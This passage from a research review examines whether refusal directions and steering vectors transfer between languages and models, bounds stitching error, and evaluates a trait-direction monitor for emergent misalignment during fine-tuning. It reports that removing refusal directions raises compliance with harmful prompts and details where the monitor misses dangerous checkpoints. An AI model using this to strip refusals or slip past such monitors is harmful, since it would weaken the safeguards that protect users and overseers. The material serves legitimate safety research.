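How well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts in the source language seems to have mattered more. They were well separated in English, less so in Belarusian and hardly at all in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction raised English compliance to 93 percent, but removing the Bashkir direction did not work even in Bashkir, where compliance fell from 88 to 72 percent. Ivanova concludes that directions from the two poorly aligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, do not transfer reliably, although removing the Tajik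 direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 percent.

### A theoretical bound on stitching error

If a direct copy fails, the next question is whether a learned map could work. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that two models with sufficiently aligned activations can be stitched together with limited error. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the activations of models A and B at the point where they join. The smallest average error of a linear map from A to B is

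$$\varepsilon^2 = \min_M \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M h_A(x) - h_B(x) \rVert^2$$

Write $R_B$ for B's own mean squared error on its task and $R_{\text{stitch}}$ for that of the best stitched network. Taking the square root of both sides, their bound becomes

$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_B} + \kappa\,\varepsilon$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how much B's later layers can magnify a difference between two activations. If the map's typical error is $\varepsilon$, B's output changes by at most about $\kappa\varepsilon$, and this adds to the error B already makes. For example, if $R_B$ is 0.04, $\kappa$ is 2 and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, the stitched network's error is at most $(0.2 + 0.2)^2 = 0.16$, four times B's own.

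$\varepsilon^2$ is related to kernel alignment because it equals the total size of B's activations minus the part that A's activations can predict. It weights each component by its variance in B, whereas CKA weights by the product of the variances in both models. The quantity in the bound is therefore closer to regression $R^2$ than to CKA.

The proof assumes a linear map, a task scored by squared error, exact averages over all inputs and a finite $\kappa$. Language models usually train on a different loss, and $\kappa$ may be so large that the bound is of little use. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives an example of such magnification. Researchers transplanted layers from altered copies of a model back into the original. Transplants near the output failed even at a CKA of about 1.00, because the last layers turned small mismatches into large changes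 in the output.

The bound guarantees a good stitch when alignment is good and $\kappa$ is small, but a stitch may still be good when alignment is poor, because B's later layers may ignore the directions that do not match.

Like the stitching penalty, this bound uses an average, so it gives little information about a rare safety feature. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the map is perfect on the others but has a squared error of 10 on the harmful ones, then $\varepsilon^2$ is still 0.01 and the bound is the same as before. But a squared error of 10 is a distance of about 3.2, and the harmful and harmless averages in the toy model are only 3 apart, so the map could place every harmful prompt among the harmless ones without changing the bound.

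### Tests of CKA and stitching loss

No published study appears to have tested whether CKA or stitching loss predicts how well a steering vector transfers from a model to its descendant. The nearest test used CKA only to choose layers, so it does not show whether a high CKA predicts a successful transfer. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) moved refusal vectors between models and compared layers matched by CKA with learned combinations of layers. For vectors from a small Llama model, CKA matching did much worse than the learned combinations when the recipient was a larger Llama, but better when it was a Qwen model.

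A single score for a pair of models also cannot predict differences between interventions. When Chen and colleagues moved language vectors from Gemma 2B to 9B, the same map preserved almost all of the German vector's effect but almost none of the Greek vector's. The pair has only one stitching loss at a given layer, so that loss could not have predicted both results.

Researchers have tested CKA as a predictor of other outcomes. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) merged 392 pairs of fine-tuned image classifiers and measured how much of the original accuracy each merge kept. They wanted to predict this from the two models before merging.

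| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.25 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.67 |
| Score for the base model's kind of pretraining | 0.64 |
| Neighbours and pretraining score multiplied together | 0.70 |

The second measure counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one model's activations are also among its ten nearest in the other's. It did far better than CKA, but so did the pretraining score alone. As in Duan's experiment, knowing a case's general category provided much of the predictive power. Regression models trained on the results of past merges also did well, but were less accurate for model families absent from their training data.

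CKA was a much better predictor in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026). CLIP matches images with text, and fine-tuning can make it forget categories it used to recognize. Across 48 fine-tuning runs, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how much of this ability remained. This may be because the CLIP study measured how far a model had moved from its starting point, while the merging study compared pairs across 14 base models. The CLIP study more closely resembles monitoring a descendant, though its outcome was a broad capability rather than a single direction.

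CKA was not reliable for choosing a single run, despite its correlation of 0.96. Among runs within two points of the best accuracy on one of the new tasks, the run selected by CKA had kept 50.1 percent of the old ability, compared with an expected 41.2 percent for a random choice. The run selected by the simple distance between embeddings before and after training had kept 56.9 percent, although that measure's overall correlation was slightly weaker.

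Other work applies CKA to interpretability findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that CKA in early layers correlated at 0.895 with how well circuits (the components responsible for a task) transferred between common and rare inputs within a model. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that CKA between language models averages 0.875 in early layers and 0.274 in late layers. It infers from this that findings about early layers should transfer between models and that findings about late layers probably will not. Copying steering vectors between models would test this inference directly.

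### Movement along trait directions

Directions in the original model's activations can also help predict whether fine-tuning is making a model misaligned. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and corrigibility. For each trait, they contrasted activations under system prompts that encouraged it with activations under prompts that discouraged it.

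Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model being fine-tuned and averaged the activations $\bar h^{(k)}$ at one layer. The movement along trait direction $d_t$ since the start of training is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t$$

A regression model then predicted the share of misaligned answers from the seven movements. The researchers fitted it for each of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs with four datasets, and tested it on runs with three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scored answers were misaligned. By this definition, 217 of the 468 test checkpoints were dangerous.

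| Input to the regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along their main shared axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven principal components of that change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
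| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of directions mattered. A monitor using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9 percent. But the trait monitor's advantage also depended on the regression method. The first row uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With ridge regression, the trait monitor missed 16.6 percent and raised false alarms on 21.1 percent, performing worse overall than the principal components with the same method.

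Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor was just detecting large changes in activations. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved activations 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted only 21 percent as much misalignment. Across all these runs, it missed 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent.

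These results show that directions copied from the original model can still carry useful information during fine-tuning, but not that each direction still works as a probe for its own trait. The monitor uses the directions as fixed axes, so its signal includes overall shifts that would invalidate a copied probe's threshold.

The monitor seldom warns in advance. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, its alarm came before the model crossed the 6 percent line four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. It is therefore mainly a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

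The monitor also needs labelled examples of dangerous training runs, and it does not transfer reliably to new settings. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints when applied to full fine-tuning of the same models. A random forest fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14B version of Qwen2.5, though refitting on that model's own runs lowered the miss rate to 16.4 percent. The original monitor also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning began, and refitting did not make it reliable.
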